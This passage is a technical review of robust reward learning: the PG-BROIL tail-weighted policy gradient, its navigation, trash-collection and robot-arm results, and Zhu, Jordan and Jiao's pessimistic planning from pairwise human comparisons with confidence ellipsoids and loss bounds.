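The linear program needs a list of states and known transitions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to problems with continuous states and unknown transitions. Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy by repeating four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
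2. Calculate the average return of these runs under every sampled reward function.
3. Find σ, the quantile that separates the tail from the other samples.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its returns, with weight λ + (1 − λ)/δ on each sample in the tail and λ on each of the others.

Evaluating the same runs under many reward functions takes more computation but no more data. At λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, a sample in the tail counts six times as much as one outside it. Every adjustment can change which samples are in the tail.

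This can also make the method unstable. In the relief example with λ = 0, an agency that sends mostly medicine considers only the second draw and moves toward blankets. Once it sends mostly blankets, it considers only the first draw and moves back. Javed and colleagues saw unstable training near λ = 0 and think this abrupt change of weights is the likely cause. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2.

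That task had a gray region with an uncertain effect on the reward. The effect was −500 or −40 with probability 5% each, 0 with probability 20%, 40 with probability 30%, and 50 with probability 40%. The mean is +5, but the average over the worst 10% of outcomes is −270. The printed reward formula subtracts these amounts, which contradicts the paper's description of the region as favorable on average. At high λ the robot crossed the region, and at low λ it took a longer path around almost all of it.

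In another task, a robot learned to pick up trash from three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. The most informative baseline is Bayesian REX, which used the same kind of posterior but maximized the mean reward. Over ten random seeds, PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in a forbidden area, while Bayesian REX collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. The posterior mean gave roughly equal weight to collecting trash and to staying in the permitted area, so a policy could score well without collecting much. Many posterior samples penalized staying in the permitted area, and PG-BROIL's tail term took those samples into account.

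The result shows that the mean of a posterior can be a poor guide when there are few comparisons. It is weaker evidence about caution in general, because the mean still had 80% of the weight in the objective and the researchers reported the best of several values of λ. In a robot-arm task, PG-BROIL averaged 1.7 steps per episode in a region of unknown value (standard deviation 7.2), and Bayesian REX averaged 13.5 (standard deviation 35.0), with only three training runs. Neither paper on BROIL tested how often a stated floor holds.

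### Pessimism from human comparisons

When people compare pairs of outcomes, a planner can also build a confidence region for the reward without a prior. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze this approach, which is relevant to language models trained on human preferences. The reward is θ·φ, where φ is a known vector of d features and θ is unknown. A person prefers outcome 1 to outcome 0 with probability

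exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

In this model, a reward difference of 1 always means a 73% chance of preferring the better outcome. This fixes the scale of the rewards but not their zero point, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

The usual method estimates θ by maximum likelihood and chooses the policy that is best under that estimate. If an outcome appears in only one comparison and wins it, raising its estimated reward always increases the likelihood, so only a bound on the size of θ limits the estimate. A planner could then choose that outcome on the strength of one comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that, because of such failures, the expected loss from using the estimate in one four-action problem stays at 0.1 or more however many comparisons the planner has.

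Their alternative scores each policy by its worst case over an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂:

(φ̄ − v)·θ̂ − f ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖

Here φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector, v is a reference vector, f is the radius, and Σ describes how well the comparisons cover each direction. A small extra term keeps Σ invertible. Like the score in the normal reward program, the formula is an estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty.

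The reference vector v can determine whether the penalty is finite. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons between them depend only on the second feature, so the data give no information about the first feature's weight. With v = 0, the penalty on both actions can be arbitrarily large, even though that weight affects both actions equally. Setting v to the features of one action removes this problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

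The radius is proportional to √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) for n comparisons. The table gives the numerator at δ = 0.05, alongside the radius of a normal 95% credible ellipsoid and the multiplier for a single policy.

| Reward parameters | √(d + ln 20) | Credible ellipsoid | One policy fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.96 | 1.645 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.28 | 1.645 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 1.645 |
| 1,000 | 31.7 | 32.8 | 1.645 |

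When there are many parameters, the number of comparisons needed for a given radius grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The proven radius also contains an unspecified constant and a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, so the theorem gives a rate but not a usable lower bound. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, such as a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the original one.

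### Would a bound for one policy do?

The answer depends on whether the planner wants a floor on the return or a limit on the loss relative to the best policy. Let J(π) be a policy's true return and L(π) its pessimistic score. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the one with the highest score, the loss is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest score. The last bracket is not positive either if L(π̂) is a valid lower bound on π̂'s return. The loss is then at most the first bracket, which is the best policy's return minus its score.

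For a Bayesian with a fixed dataset and a normal posterior, a multiplier of 1.645 is enough for the floor of π̂. But π* depends on the unknown rewards, so limiting the first bracket requires a bound that covers every policy that might be best. Over repeated datasets, π* is fixed and π̂ varies, so the floor has to hold for every π̂ the data might select.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the hardest problems with good coverage, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times √(d/n). A smaller multiplier therefore cannot remove the dependence on the number of parameters, d. This worst-case result does not show that a Bayesian needs the large radius to get a floor, or that the large radius gives the best policy in a typical problem.

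A planner who can list the candidate policies before seeing the data has an intermediate option, a union bound over those policies. With 1,000 candidates and normal errors, this gives a multiplier of 3.9, compared with 32.8 for the full ellipsoid with 1,000 reward parameters.

None of these papers compares a credible region for rewards with a quantile or tail average from the same posterior, as Lobo and colleagues did for transitions. The nearest comparison is Brown and colleagues' grid test, where BROIL had a higher mean and CVaR than LPAL, an earlier method that takes the worst case over a fixed set of weights. That set includes rewards that contradict the demonstration, so it is much cruder than a credible region. The test also scored both methods on the same posterior that BROIL had used to optimize its policy. A more direct test would give every method the same draws and baseline, then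 score the policies on fresh draws. For a normal posterior, the multipliers already show how the methods differ. An experiment would be most informative for the irregular posteriors that result from only a few demonstrations or comparisons.
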